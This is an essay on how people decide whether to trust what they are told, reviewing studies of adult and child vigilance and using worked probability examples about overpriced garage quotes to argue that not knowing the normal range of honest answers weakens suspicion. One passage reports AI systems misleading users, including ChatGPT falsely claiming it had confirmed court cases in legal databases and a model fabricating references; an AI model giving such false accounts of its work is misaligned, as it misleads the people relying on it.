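# How users' uncertainty about legitimate variation weakens their vigilance against AI deception

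## How people decide what to believe and when to check

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people assess how much to believe what others tell them. Researchers first studied it in conversations between people, and more recently in people's interactions with AI systems. People assess a claim partly by comparing it with what they already know, which works poorly when they know little about the subject. If they don't know how much honest answers to a question vary, a false answer may look ordinary to them, and they may not check it. Nobody has tested this hypothesis as a whole, and the evidence for its parts comes from separate studies of children, customers and computer users.

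Suppose a traveller arrives at a guesthouse in a country she has never visited, and the owner adds 15 euros to the bill "for linen". She cannot tell whether every guesthouse in town charges for linen, the owner has misread his price list, or he made the fee up when he saw her passport.

Honest guesthouses may charge different amounts for linen, such as 5 euros at one and 9 at another. Differences between answers that are all acceptable are legitimate variation, and the spread of answers that honest and competent sources would give is the normal range. A resident knows the range roughly and sees at once that 15 euros falls outside it. The traveller would need a benchmark, meaning something to compare the 15 euros with, such as a tariff on the wall, her memory of earlier stays, or the price next door. Looking for one is a check, which is any act that gathers further evidence on a claim. She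 could also leave, which is withdrawal, or pay. If the owner did invent the fee, he has deceived her. Deception is causing a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's goal, and it doesn't require an outright lie. The owner could also deceive her by not mentioning that linen is optional, or by showing her only the most expensive of three price lists.

### Judging the speaker and judging the claim

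*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from a conflict of interest between listeners and speakers. A listener wants information that is true and relevant, while a speaker wants to produce some effect and does best by saying whatever will produce it, true or not. Since people keep talking to each other anyway, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where a pedestrian trusts the people around her but half-consciously tracks their paths and becomes more alert when someone lurches. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust.

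Some of this vigilance concerns the source. A good informant has to be competent, meaning she has the information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the topic and the occasion. In one of the paper's examples, you can generally believe Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The rest concerns the content, and whether it fits with what the listener believes. Nobody can test a sentence against everything she knows, so Sperber and colleagues propose a more limited check. Understanding a sentence already brings some related beliefs to mind, and the listener can notice contradictions with those beliefs with little extra effort.

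When someone contradicts a belief of yours, your response depends on whether you have more confidence in the source or in the belief. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, you dismiss him. If you guessed that Gil was in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct yourself, because he ought to know and your guess was weak. You have to stop and decide which to give up only when the source and the belief both seem solid.

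The traveller has no firm belief about linen fees, so the owner's claim doesn't contradict anything she believes. At most, she vaguely expects sheets to come with the bed, which would make this like the Gil case. A local owner ought to know the local custom, so she corrects her expectation and thinks she has learned something about the country. She ends up with a false belief even though her vigilance worked as the theory describes.

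Judging the source works little better. People usually establish competence by having caught someone being right or wrong before, which again requires a benchmark. As for honesty, Sperber and colleagues concede that detecting lies from behaviour is hard, even for trained observers and even when the liar is three years old. In an experiment they cite, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed participants faces for a tenth of a second, and their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at .73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that people form impressions quickly, but not that those impressions are accurate. The traveller does have one clue that requires no benchmark, which is that the owner gains from the fee. But he would gain just as much from a genuine fee, so the clue gives her a reason to be careful but doesn't help her work out whether this fee is genuine.

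Research on advice gives some idea of how much it matters to have an answer of one's own. In these studies, people make an estimate, see someone else's, and may then revise their own. The weight they give the advice is |*f* − *i*| / |*a* − *i*|, where *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final answer. Someone who guesses 60, sees 80 and settles on 65 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. People usually give advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.3.

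In the first experiment of *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. On one question, the experimenters presented each participant's own answer as a stranger's advice and an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer. Seventy-six people did not notice. In this and three further experiments, participants who missed the switch leaned towards whichever number they thought was theirs. So even a poor benchmark makes people resist advice, and a deceiver who could plant one would benefit from that resistance.

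The traveller is in a similar position to the participants in an earlier study that Trouche and colleagues cite. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that when people had no chance to form their own opinion as a benchmark, they used other people's opinions in a largely unbiased way instead of discounting them as usual. But the participants were making low-stakes estimates, and their advisers had no reason to mislead them. The study is about how much weight people give a claim, and it doesn't show whether they would check it.

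### What children must already know

*Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) describes a standard experiment in developmental psychology on how children judge sources. Three- and four-year-olds watch two speakers name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The speakers then name an object the child has never seen. One calls it a "mido", the other a "toma", and the experimenter asks the child which it is. Children who have worked out which speaker is reliable tend to take that speaker's word. Psychologists call this preference for learning from some sources over others "selective trust".

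The design works only because the children already know the names of the familiar objects and can use them to check what each speaker says. If both speakers named only unfamiliar objects, the children couldn't tell who was accurate and would have to judge the speakers by something else, such as their appearance or accent.

Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, reversed the usual order by giving children the claims before the evidence of who was reliable. Forty-two five-year-olds first saw two women point at different odd objects, each calling hers "the Mido". The children then heard the same women name a baby, an apple, a ball and a bicycle, and one of them got every name wrong (she called the baby a car). When the experimenter then asked for the Mido, 69% of the children chose the object that the reliable woman had pointed to. In a second test,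 without the women on the screen, 74% did. More than half of those who chose her object in the first test gave her reliability as their reason. These children had remembered two claims they could not assess, and chose between them once they learned which woman was reliable. Their beliefs in the meantime are unknown, because nobody asked them to choose until the end.

Children sometimes learn words from speakers who have been wrong before. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026), in *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity in children's novel word learning*, taught new words to 24 children aged four to seven. The children retained words for unfamiliar objects from accurate and inaccurate speakers alike, but did poorly when a speaker used a new word for an object whose name they already knew. A study this small could easily have missed a modest effect of accuracy. Children can also remember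 a word without believing it is correct. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, four- and five-year-olds could recall which object an ignorant speaker had named, but sided with a knowledgeable speaker when asked what things are really called.

### Rejecting what one cannot assess, or believing it

Researchers disagree about how vigilant people are, and the disagreement matters a good deal for the traveller.

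Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the 2010 paper, thinks people are too hard to influence. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he gave the evolutionary reasoning that animals that got mostly noise or harm from others' signals would evolve to ignore them. He points out that chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to show them where something is. He expects people to ignore most of what they disagree with when they cannot tell where a claim comes from or argue with whoever made it. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, he said the main effect of a confusing information environment is that "we don't trust enough".

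If Mercier is right, a traveller who cannot judge the fee should tend to leave. But the argument has a gap, because what he calls plausibility checking depends on a conflict with prior beliefs. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019), the more a message conflicts with those beliefs, the more likely people are to reject it. A linen fee conflicts with very little that a traveller believes. The prediction that the traveller will leave therefore rests on the evolutionary argument, which concerns a species over many generations and may not describe a tired person at a reception desk. Mercier opens his book on the subject, *Not Born Yesterday*, with an account of how a con artist got 20 euros out of him.

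In *When to believe lies*, the deception researcher Timothy Levine describes belief as the default. People are mostly honest, listeners mostly believe them, and listeners don't consider that someone might be lying until something triggers the thought. The trigger can be a visible motive, a warning from a third party, or a statement the listener already knows to be false. Listeners can recognize a false statement this way only if they already know something to compare it with. Levine draws on hundreds of lie-detection experiments in which people averaged 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They also believed more often than they doubted, even when the experimenters had warned them that some of the messages were false. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI and misinformation. On Levine's account, the traveller pays the fee without wondering whether it is real.

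The 54% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants had to judge messages on the spot, so it mostly measures how well people read faces, voices and wording. We can learn little from it about people who can easily ask someone else. The bias towards belief is more informative, and it starts early. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal and colleagues reported that three-year-olds kept searching for a sticker where an adult falsely said it was, even though each failed search gave them a benchmark for checking her claims. Children whom she misled by placing an arrow soon learned to look in the other place.

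An older experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues comes closer to the traveller's situation. Participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal saying whether it was true. As predicted, people who were distracted during the signal remembered false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Like Gilbert's participants, the traveller has no benchmark for judging what she is told, but she does have a stake in whether it is true, so the result does not apply directly to her.

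Default trust may also be sensible. Levy (2022) argues in *In Trust We Trust* that scientists depend on far more work than they could verify, so they check only when something strikes them as "off". He discusses a Twitter account that the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin created for an invented anthropologist at Arizona State University. Followers argued with the anthropologist's opinions, but few doubted that she taught there. Levy thinks they behaved responsibly, and he is probably right about academic life. But his rule depends on people being able to tell when something is off, which requires some idea of what is normal.

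The philosopher Joseph Shieber accepts that people are poor at detecting lies, but argues in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* that they are vigilant about status rather than truth. His evidence includes a 2009 study in which adults and children judged politicians' competence from photographs alone. Their judgements predicted election results with over 70% accuracy, although faces are no guide to intelligence. A traveller who is vigilant in this way would be weighing the owner's standing and her own embarrassment at querying 15 euros. The Mido experiments fit this view poorly, because neither woman had any obvious advantage in status and most of the children still sided with the one who got the names right.

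Mercier's view predicts that a listener with no benchmark will withdraw, while Levine's predicts that they will accept what they hear without checking. Watching what people do could distinguish the two. The idea that an unknown normal range weakens vigilance is closer to Levine's view, since it implies that one of his triggers for suspicion is missing. How suspicious an odd answer should make someone is a separate question, which one can work out with probabilities.

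### How much checking is right

Checking helps people avoid adopting a source's errors, but if they check everything, they redo the work the source was supposed to save them. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, uses the term "calibrated vigilance" for scrutinizing a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be.

He borrows two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how readily she trusts. A missing benchmark damages sensitivity, and shifting the criterion cannot repair that. Take 100 answers, 10 of them false, and a person with time to check 20. If she cannot tell which ones look odd, she picks more or less at random and catches 2 false answers on average. Suppose instead that she knows enough for 8 of the false answers and 12 of the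 true ones to strike her as odd. The same 20 checks now catch 8. Without that knowledge she would have to check 80 answers to do as well. (The numbers are invented, but the relation holds generally.)

Kubsch judges calibration by the evidence a person holds. Someone who accepts a false claim therefore counts as calibrated if her knowledge gives her no reason to doubt it, and that could describe the traveller who pays. But Kubsch also says that a gap in one's knowledge should itself prompt wider scrutiny, which seems more useful. A traveller who doesn't know the normal range can still notice that she doesn't know it and ask to see the tariff. Whether people do notice is an empirical question, and Kubsch says that vigilance as a measured disposition remains untested, especially where an AI system is confidently wrong.

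AI systems make it harder to judge whether a source is reliable. Kubsch points out that their fluent, confident prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. Magnus notes in *On trusting chatbots* that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and that its developers may alter it between conversations. A chatbot's past accuracy, such as getting familiar names right, is therefore weaker evidence about its next answer than a person's would be.

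Magnus also argues that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so sincerity does not apply to them. The definition of deception given above applies even if this is true, because it requires only that an AI system cause a false belief in a way that serves its goal, meaning whatever result its training or instructions steer it towards. AI systems sometimes mislead people in ways that fit this definition. In 2023, ChatGPT told a lawyer that it had confirmed certain court cases in legal databases, but the cases did not exist and it could not consult a database. In 2026, Ghareeb and colleagues, whom Kubsch cites, found that a leading model fabricated 44.5% of the references in research proposals it drafted without grounding in the literature.

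## Why an unknown normal range can hide a false answer

Anna, Ben and Clara each take a car to a garage they have never used, and each gets a quote of 140 euros for the same repair. Honest garages all charge about the same in Anna's town, but their prices vary widely in Ben's. Clara has just moved and doesn't know which kind of town she lives in. The made-up numbers below illustrate how to calculate how suspicious each of them should be.

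In every town, 95% of garages are honest, and their quotes average 100 euros. The other 5% mislead customers, for example by listing work the car doesn't need, and their quotes average 140 euros. Both sets of quotes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation, *s*, which is 10 euros in Anna's town and 40 in Ben's. About two thirds of honest quotes therefore lie between 90 and 110 euros in Anna's town, and between 60 and 140 in Ben's.

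Among 10,000 quotes from Anna's town, about 20 misleading ones and practically no honest ones round to 140 euros, so Anna can be about 99% sure that the garage is misleading her. Among 10,000 quotes from Ben's town, about 5 misleading ones and 57 honest ones round to 140 euros, so for Ben the chance of deception is 5 in 62, or about 8%.

Clara thinks the two kinds of town are equally likely, so she should pool the two batches. Of the 82 quotes of 140 euros, 25 are misleading, so the chance of deception is about 30%. But 62 of the 82 come from a town like Ben's, so the quote should also raise her probability that prices vary widely, from 50% to about 76%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". When two causes could have produced the same observation, evidence for one weakens the case for the other. Clara's odd quote is evidence about both the garage and the town, and the more she attributes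 it to wide price variation in the town, the less reason it gives her to suspect the garage.

The general formula uses odds. The odds of deception after seeing a quote are the starting odds (here 5 to 95, or 1 to 19) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the quote is from a misleading garage than from an honest one. For a quote *x*, the natural logarithm of that ratio is

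((*x* − 100)² − (*x* − 140)²) / 2*s*² = 40(*x* − 120) / *s*²

A quote of 120 euros, halfway between the two centres, is no evidence either way. Above that, the evidence of a false answer grows with the quote but shrinks with the square of the spread. At 140 euros the logarithm is 8 in Anna's town and 0.5 in Ben's, where the spread is four times as wide and the evidence is therefore a sixteenth as strong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses a model of the same form, with two bell curves of equal spread, to measure how AI agents respond when users pressure them to change an answer.

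### When a check pays

Suppose a second mechanic charges 15 euros to look at the car and always spots unnecessary work, which saves the customer 40 euros when there is any. The check saves money on average if the chance of deception is above 15/40, or 37.5%, so only Anna should pay for it.

| | Spread of honest quotes | Chance that a quote of 140 is misleading | Average saving from a check | Quote at which a check begins to pay |
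|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 99% | 40 euros | about 126 euros |
| Ben | 40 | 8% | 3 euros | about 217 euros |
| Clara | 10 or 40 | 30% | 12 euros | about 217 euros |

The last column comes from the formula. A chance of 37.5% means odds of 0.6. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the likelihood ratio must reach 0.6 × 19 = 11.4, whose natural logarithm is 2.43. Solving for the quote gives *x* = 120 + 2.43*s*²/40.

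Clara's threshold is surprising because she is only half convinced that prices vary, yet she should wait as long as Ben. As the quote rises, her suspicion peaks at about 31% near 143 euros and then falls. At 170 euros it is only 16%, because by then she is 99% sure that she lives in a town like Ben's. Part of this fall comes from the example's assumption that misleading quotes cluster around 140 euros, which makes a quote of 170 unlikely in Anna's town even from a dishonest garage. If dishonest garages there charged whatever they liked, Clara's suspicion would fall less.

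Clara's decision is also a close call. With a starting suspicion of 7% instead of 5%, she should pay for the check at 140 euros, whereas Ben would have to start at about 27%. The calculation also ignores what she would learn for next time. A second opinion would give her some idea of local prices, and if that were worth even 3 euros to her, the check would be worth buying. The example shows that someone who is neither lazy nor gullible can reason correctly, skip the check and still face a 30% chance of being deceived. But because the decision is so close, it doesn't prove that people in Clara's position should accept what they hear.

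### Checks that are hard to interpret

The second mechanic may contradict the first. If Clara can't tell which of them to believe and picks one at random, her check will expose a deception only half the time. That halves the average saving and doubles the chance of deception at which the check pays for itself, to 75%. Anna would still check. In general the threshold is 15/(40*d*), where *d* is the probability that the check exposes a deception. If *d* is below 37.5%, the check isn't worth its price even to a customer who is certain she is being deceived. A customer without a benchmark may therefore be less suspicious than she should be and also have less to gain from acting on her suspicion.

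Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives another example from car repair. If your new brake pads work well, you know that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. You could ask how often your friends' mechanics recommend new pads. But your friends may drive differently or on different roads, so a different rate doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is cheating. To find out whether anyone is, Levy says, you would need a large sample of drivers randomly assigned to mechanics.

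In some fields, outsiders may never be able to interpret a check. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can judge its results. Anyone can see whether a car starts after a repair, or whether an axe-thrower hits the target. In "subtle" fields outsiders have no such test, and Nguyen himself cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders still have some reason to trust particle physics, a subtle field, because nuclear reactors work and the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. A subtle field with no connection to an obvious one is a "cognitive island", where only an expert can recognize an expert. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the likeliest candidates. He suggests that high finance, though not a true island, was obscure enough to work like one for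 a while before the mortgage crash.

Another philosopher, Michael Cholbi, had argued that only people who don't need moral advice can identify an expert to give it. Nguyen thinks this wrongly divides everyone into experts and complete novices, when most people know something. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that a student, on reflection, finds better than her own, she has good grounds for thinking that the adviser knows more. But Nguyen worries that she uses her own judgement to recognize the better arguments. If her judgement is bad enough, she will choose bad advisers, they will confirm her mistakes, and she will trust people like them even more. He calls this a "runaway echo chamber", and it can form around someone who is careful and honest.

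In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann is more hopeful, at least about science. He agrees that laypeople cannot judge experts by how convincing they sound, and that track records help only in some fields. But he argues that laypeople can know that science, when it works properly, admits only trained or talented people, makes them compete and rewards critical thinking. Without assessing any scientific claims themselves, laypeople can then treat scientists as experts unless they learn that something has gone wrong, and follow the consensus among them.

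Levy would say that this method runs into the same difficulty. A consensus is good evidence if the people in it reached their views independently enough, and critics of climate science allege that climate scientists did not. Judging how much scientists in a field ought to rely on one another takes expertise. On Levy's account, people use credentials and consensus to extend trust they already have, which works well for those who started by trusting the right institutions. Grundmann's method still seems better for someone with a question on which scientists agree. It does little for Clara, because no group of independent experts has reached a consensus about her brake pads.

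Some evidence suggests that laypeople can judge expertise better than the philosophers fear. In *How experts and novices judge other peoples knowledgeability from language use*, participants read two people's descriptions of images on subjects such as basketball and cartoons, and picked the more knowledgeable person 65% of the time. That is better than guessing, but basketball is not a cognitive island. Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulated communities whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who had outperformed them. The communities learned whom to defer to, and learned faster when members shared what they knew about reputations. But the simulated members could find out who had done better, which Nguyen's novices cannot do.

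### A source that nobody has caught

People usually have some history with a source. Suppose Clara has used the garage three times before and noticed nothing wrong. If a dishonest garage cheats on every visit and she would notice half the time, the chance that she would miss the cheating all three times is one in eight. Her starting suspicion should therefore fall from 5% to about 0.7%, and the quote of 140 euros should raise it to only 5%, compared with 30% for a garage she didn't know.

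But Clara doesn't know what repairs should cost, so perhaps she would notice a problem only one time in ten. Even a dishonest garage would then have a 73% chance of getting through three visits without her noticing anything, so those visits are very weak evidence of honesty. Her suspicion after the quote should be about 24%. If she reasons as though she would have noticed, she gives the garage credit for a clean record that partly reflects her own ignorance. Nguyen describes a sound version of this inference, which he takes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. You can conclude that no meteor hit a major city yesterday because somebody would have told you by now, but the inference fails when nobody was in a position to notice.

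People also get fewer reminders to check a source that has made no visible mistakes. Children, for example, check a speaker's surprising claims more after hearing her make obvious mistakes.

### Adding the source's motives

Clara could also consider what the garage stands to gain. Most research on trust had dealt with competence, and no model specified how a rational listener should combine a speaker's incentives with her intentions. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, proposed one. In it, a speaker who recommends something cares about

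*R*<sub>joint</sub> = λ*R*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*R*<sub>S</sub>

where *R*<sub>L</sub> is the listener's reward if she follows the advice, *R*<sub>S</sub> is the speaker's own reward, and λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 she cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about herself. The higher the joint reward she expects from a recommendation, the more likely she is to make it. The listener reasons backwards: given what this person is like and what she stands to gain, how good does the option have to be for her to recommend it?

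*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two preregistered tests, whose main analyses the researchers fixed in advance. The first had 626 participants in the United States. Some read that a person had researched credit cards extensively, thought one called DoubleCash was the best and urged them to sign up. This person was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants saw all sixteen combinations and, for each, rated on a seven-point scale whether the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Other participants did the same for a house or a medical prescription.

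They believed the recommendation less as the bonus grew, and more when they thought the adviser cared about them. As the model predicts, the bonus also reduced their belief less when they thought the adviser cared. This is explaining away again, with the opposite effect on trust. A large bonus lowers trust because it explains the recommendation even if the card is no good, whereas Clara becomes less suspicious because a wide price range explains the quote even if the garage is honest.

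The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at .94 or higher in all three scenarios. However, a much cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, fitted the individual ratings slightly better overall, with both explaining about 32% of the variance. The rational model did better only when the researchers looked at how ratings changed from one bonus to the next.

So the second experiment, with 555 participants, used cases where the crude rule should fail. For example, the referral bonus was now split equally between the adviser and the person signing up. A larger bonus benefited both, and participants trusted the advice more as the bonus rose. The rational model's correlations with average ratings were again high, at .96, while the crude rule's were negative in all three scenarios. People can evidently consider how a speaker's gain relates to their own. But they had a good deal of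 help, as the researchers explained that the rewards were linked, told participants whether they had understood, explained it again, and excluded 83 people who still hadn't understood.

These results are some evidence that people can protect themselves without a benchmark. Participants knew nothing about the DoubleCash card and still discounted biased advice. If a similar clue raised Clara's starting suspicion from 5% to 10%, the quote of 140 euros would raise it to 48%, and she should pay for the check. But participants saw the exact size of each bonus side by side, which made the bonuses easy to compare, whereas garages seldom disclose what they earn from an unnecessary repair.

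### True statements that mislead

*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) models deception by omission. In its example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A credulous listener, who assumes that the investigator only wants to inform, learns quickly from honest speakers but is easy to manipulate. A vigilant listener allows that the investigator may have an agenda and considers what else he could have said. This listener reasons that the investigator would surely have said so if most patients had improved. The vigilant listener gets closer to the truth even with speakers who only want to persuade, but learns more slowly.

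Real people do some of this. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) extends the same family of models to speakers with a hidden agenda and tests the idea in a game called the Stick Contest. Weak evidence for a conclusion could make people believe it less if they expected the speaker to argue for it with the strongest evidence available. Fang and colleagues' abstract describes no experiment with human listeners. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in AI agents, a later study by Fang's group found that people are not vigilant towards inferences that a speaker can anticipate and exploit.

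Noticing an omission takes background knowledge as well. A patient can ask why the investigator said "some" only because she knows that "most" was an option. If Clara doesn't know that garages often offer reconditioned parts at half the price, a quote that lists only new parts won't seem selective to her. She would then be ignorant of what honest garages usually mention as well as what they charge.

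### What remains untested

The experiments on advice support one assumption behind Clara's calculation, that people weigh competing explanations for what a source tells them and adjust their trust in roughly the right direction. They don't show that people do this when the spread is unknown. No participant had to work out from a single odd answer how much honest answers vary, and Clara's calculation depends mostly on that step. A real Clara might never consider the spread. She might take 140 euros to be what the repair costs and be less suspicious than the calculation implies, or she might assume that all garages charge about the same and be far more suspicious.

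Participants couldn't check anything either. They gave ratings, so the experiments don't show whether people weigh the effort of checking against what it would probably save them, or walk away instead. The calculation doesn't include walking away as an option.

It also assumes that dishonest garages' quotes centre on 140 euros whoever the customer is. In practice a garage could charge Anna 125 euros and Ben 215 without making a check worthwhile for either. It would do best to look for customers who don't know the local prices, much as taxi drivers in an experiment in Athens overcharged passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the tariff. It could also change what customers believe is normal. In *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026), listeners infer from a speaker's motives how her lies are likely to relate to the truth, and a strategic speaker can mislead them about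 that relation. A mechanic could more simply remark that local prices vary a lot. If that raises Clara's confidence in a wide range from 50% to 80% before she sees the quote, her suspicion at 140 euros drops from 30% to 15%.

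## Children and the false claim of a foreign-accented adult

Clara had to guess whether prices vary in her town, and a child listening to someone with a foreign accent may face a similar question. The speaker seems to come from a place where things could be different, and the child doesn't know how different. If uncertainty about the normal range weakens vigilance, children should check an odd claim from such a speaker less often than the same claim from a local. In *The Quest for Truth*, St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which children could check such a claim themselves in a few seconds, without giving anything up.

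### Five dolls and a minute alone

The 144 children were between five and seven years old and came from the Toronto area. Each met a woman sitting at a table with five white Russian dolls of different sizes. The largest doll weighed about 168 grams and the smallest about 16. The woman asked which was the heaviest, and the child pointed to the largest. (The researchers left out three children who didn't.) The woman then said that the smallest doll was the heaviest, and asked again.

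She then moved the dolls within the child's reach, said she was going next door to use her phone, and stayed away for a minute. The researchers counted children as having tested the claim if they picked up the smallest doll and at least one other. When the woman came back, she asked whether the child wanted to tell her anything, then asked again which doll was the heaviest.

The researchers randomly assigned 71 children to a woman with a local accent and 73 to a woman with a Ukrainian or Mandarin accent.

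| | Local accent | Foreign accent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed at first that the smallest doll was heaviest | 87% | 86% |
| Tested the claim | 72% | 48% |
| Told the woman she was wrong | 28% | 15% |
| Agreed with her after she returned | 38% | 59% |
| Agreed after she returned, among those who had tested | 29% | 43% |
| Agreed after she returned, among those who had not tested | 60% | 74% |

Accent made no difference to the children's first answers, but there was a clear difference in their testing of the claim, the clearest in the study. If accent had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance in about three experiments out of a thousand.

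The later answers are weaker evidence. A direct comparison of 38% and 59% shows a clear difference (*p* = .01), but the more relevant test, whether children changed their answers more when the woman had a local accent, gave a marginal result (*p* = .07, where researchers usually require less than .05).

St. Pierre and colleagues attribute the gap in the later answers to the gap in testing, but testing appears to account for only roughly 7 of the 21 percentage points. If the children with the foreign-accented women had tested as often as the others, and the rates in the last two rows had stayed the same, about 52% of them would still have agreed at the end. Among children who had tested the same amount, those with a foreign-accented woman agreed more often than those with a local one, which accounts for the rest of the gap. That remainder could easily be chance (*p* = .29), because the groups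 were small.

Children who agreed with the woman may not have believed her. Of those who tested her claim by holding both dolls, 29% or 43% still told her that the 16-gram doll was the heavier one. Forgetting doesn't explain much of this, since all but 10 of the 144 children could recall which doll she had named. Some of the children were probably being polite, and some who agreed the first time may have been polite then too.

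### Why fewer children lifted the dolls

One explanation St. Pierre and colleagues offer is that the children were more open to odd facts from a foreign-accented speaker. Children infer that such speakers are not from around here, so perhaps they thought the dolls also came from far away, where smaller dolls might be heavier. On this explanation, the child allows for a wider range of legitimate variation in dolls, and the claim falls within it, so checking seems unnecessary.

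Another possible explanation is that the children took the foreign-accented women less seriously. A strange claim is less surprising from someone you don't expect to be right, so they may have dismissed it without testing it. Or they may have felt less free to touch the dolls, since the woman had moved them closer but never said the child could pick them up. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, children waited longer for a second treat when the experimenter differed from them in race and accent. They may have felt too uncomfortable to take the treat in front of them.

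All three explanations account for the lower rate of testing, but they differ on what children should do when the woman asks again. Children who had dismissed her claim should have gone back to the largest doll, yet 59% chose the smallest. Dismissal can explain this only if the children thought she was wrong and agreed with her anyway, both times. Openness is a simpler explanation, because children who believed her and didn't test the claim had no reason to change their minds.

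Discomfort also explains this, since a child too shy to touch a doll may be too shy to contradict an adult. Among the children who had tested the doll, 39% told a local woman that she was wrong, but only 24% told a foreign-accented woman, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .11). Discomfort fits this difference because those children may still have been shy. Openness to the idea that foreign dolls are different doesn't, because they had just felt that the doll was light.

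Dismissal therefore looks like the weakest of the three explanations on its own, but these data cannot separate openness from discomfort. An experimenter could try to separate them by having the same woman, with a local accent, present two sets of dolls. She could say that one set came from a distant country and the other from a nearby shop, and tell the children that they may pick up either. If they still tested the distant dolls less, shyness around a foreigner could not be the reason.

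The researchers also asked how often the children heard non-local accents in daily life, and the answer didn't predict what the children did. This is only weak evidence about openness, because hearing accents teaches a child very little about how much dolls weigh. Exposure might matter more where knowing many people from abroad gives a child a better idea of what is normal for them, and so makes the child less lenient.

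The accents may not be responsible. Only four women played the part, two for each accent, so the children may have reacted to something else about them. The researchers trained the women to behave alike and included one white and one Chinese or Chinese-Canadian woman in each pair, but that doesn't rule out differences in manner. Accented speech can also be harder to learn from. In *The Impact of Accented Input on Spanish-English Bilingual Children's Word Learning* (2026), bilingual children learned new words less well from a speaker with an unfamiliar Korean accent than from a speaker of General American English, but learned equally well from one with a familiar Spanish accent. But trouble understanding the speaker probably doesn't explain the doll results, because nearly all the children remembered the claim.

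### Noticing an error without counting it against the speaker

A child can notice a speaker's error without thinking her a less reliable source. Rett and White (2022), in *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers*, measured noticing the error and judging the source separately. Eighty children aged five and six heard two women name familiar objects. Both women used the right names, but one made grammatical errors such as "That am a ball" and "That be a fork". Each woman then called a different unfamiliar object a "mido", and the child had to decide which object was the mido. Half the children heard two native English speakers, and the other half heard two women with Chinese accents.

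With native speakers, the children chose the grammatical woman's object on 75% of trials. With foreign-accented speakers, they did so on 58%, which was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The experimenter then said that one of the women had said silly things and asked which. The children picked the ungrammatical woman 68% of the time with native speakers and 75% with foreign-accented ones, a difference that could easily be chance. So they noticed the errors about equally well in both cases, but gave them less weight when the women had a foreign accent.

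This seems a sensible way to treat the errors. When a native speaker says "that am", a child may wonder what else she gets wrong. A foreign-accented speaker makes such an error because she learned English later, so it gives the child little evidence about whether she knows what a mido is. The women were not deceiving anyone, and both had named every familiar object correctly. The experiment shows that allowing for legitimate variation can work well.

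Children's allowance for foreign speakers' errors also had a limit. In a second experiment, 40 other children heard the same two accented women, but one of them got the word order wrong, as in "That a friendly dog is". The children chose the grammatical woman's object on 77.5% of trials. In Clara's case, some quotes would be too high even for a town where prices vary a lot. Rett and White cannot say whether word-order errors mattered more because they are more serious or because foreign speakers make them less often. The experiment also had no native speakers for comparison, so the children may still have been somewhat lenient.

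Rett and White suggest several reasons why children make this allowance. They may have met foreign speakers who made mistakes. They may assume that accents and mistakes both come from being foreign. Or they may be responding to the speech itself. Foreign-accented speech varies more in its sounds and rhythm, and a listener who hears that variation may expect the speaker to vary in other ways too. This last idea is closest to the reasoning in Clara's example, since the child would be estimating the normal range from a sample. The researchers couldn't tell which reason was right because they didn't collect detailed histories of the children's exposure to accents. But learners of English seldom make the particular errors in the first experiment, as the researchers point out, so if the children expected mistakes, they expected mistakes in general.

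The "silly" question told the children that one of the women had said something silly, so it may have drawn their attention to errors they hadn't been thinking about. But they could evidently recall the errors, which shows that the errors had registered.

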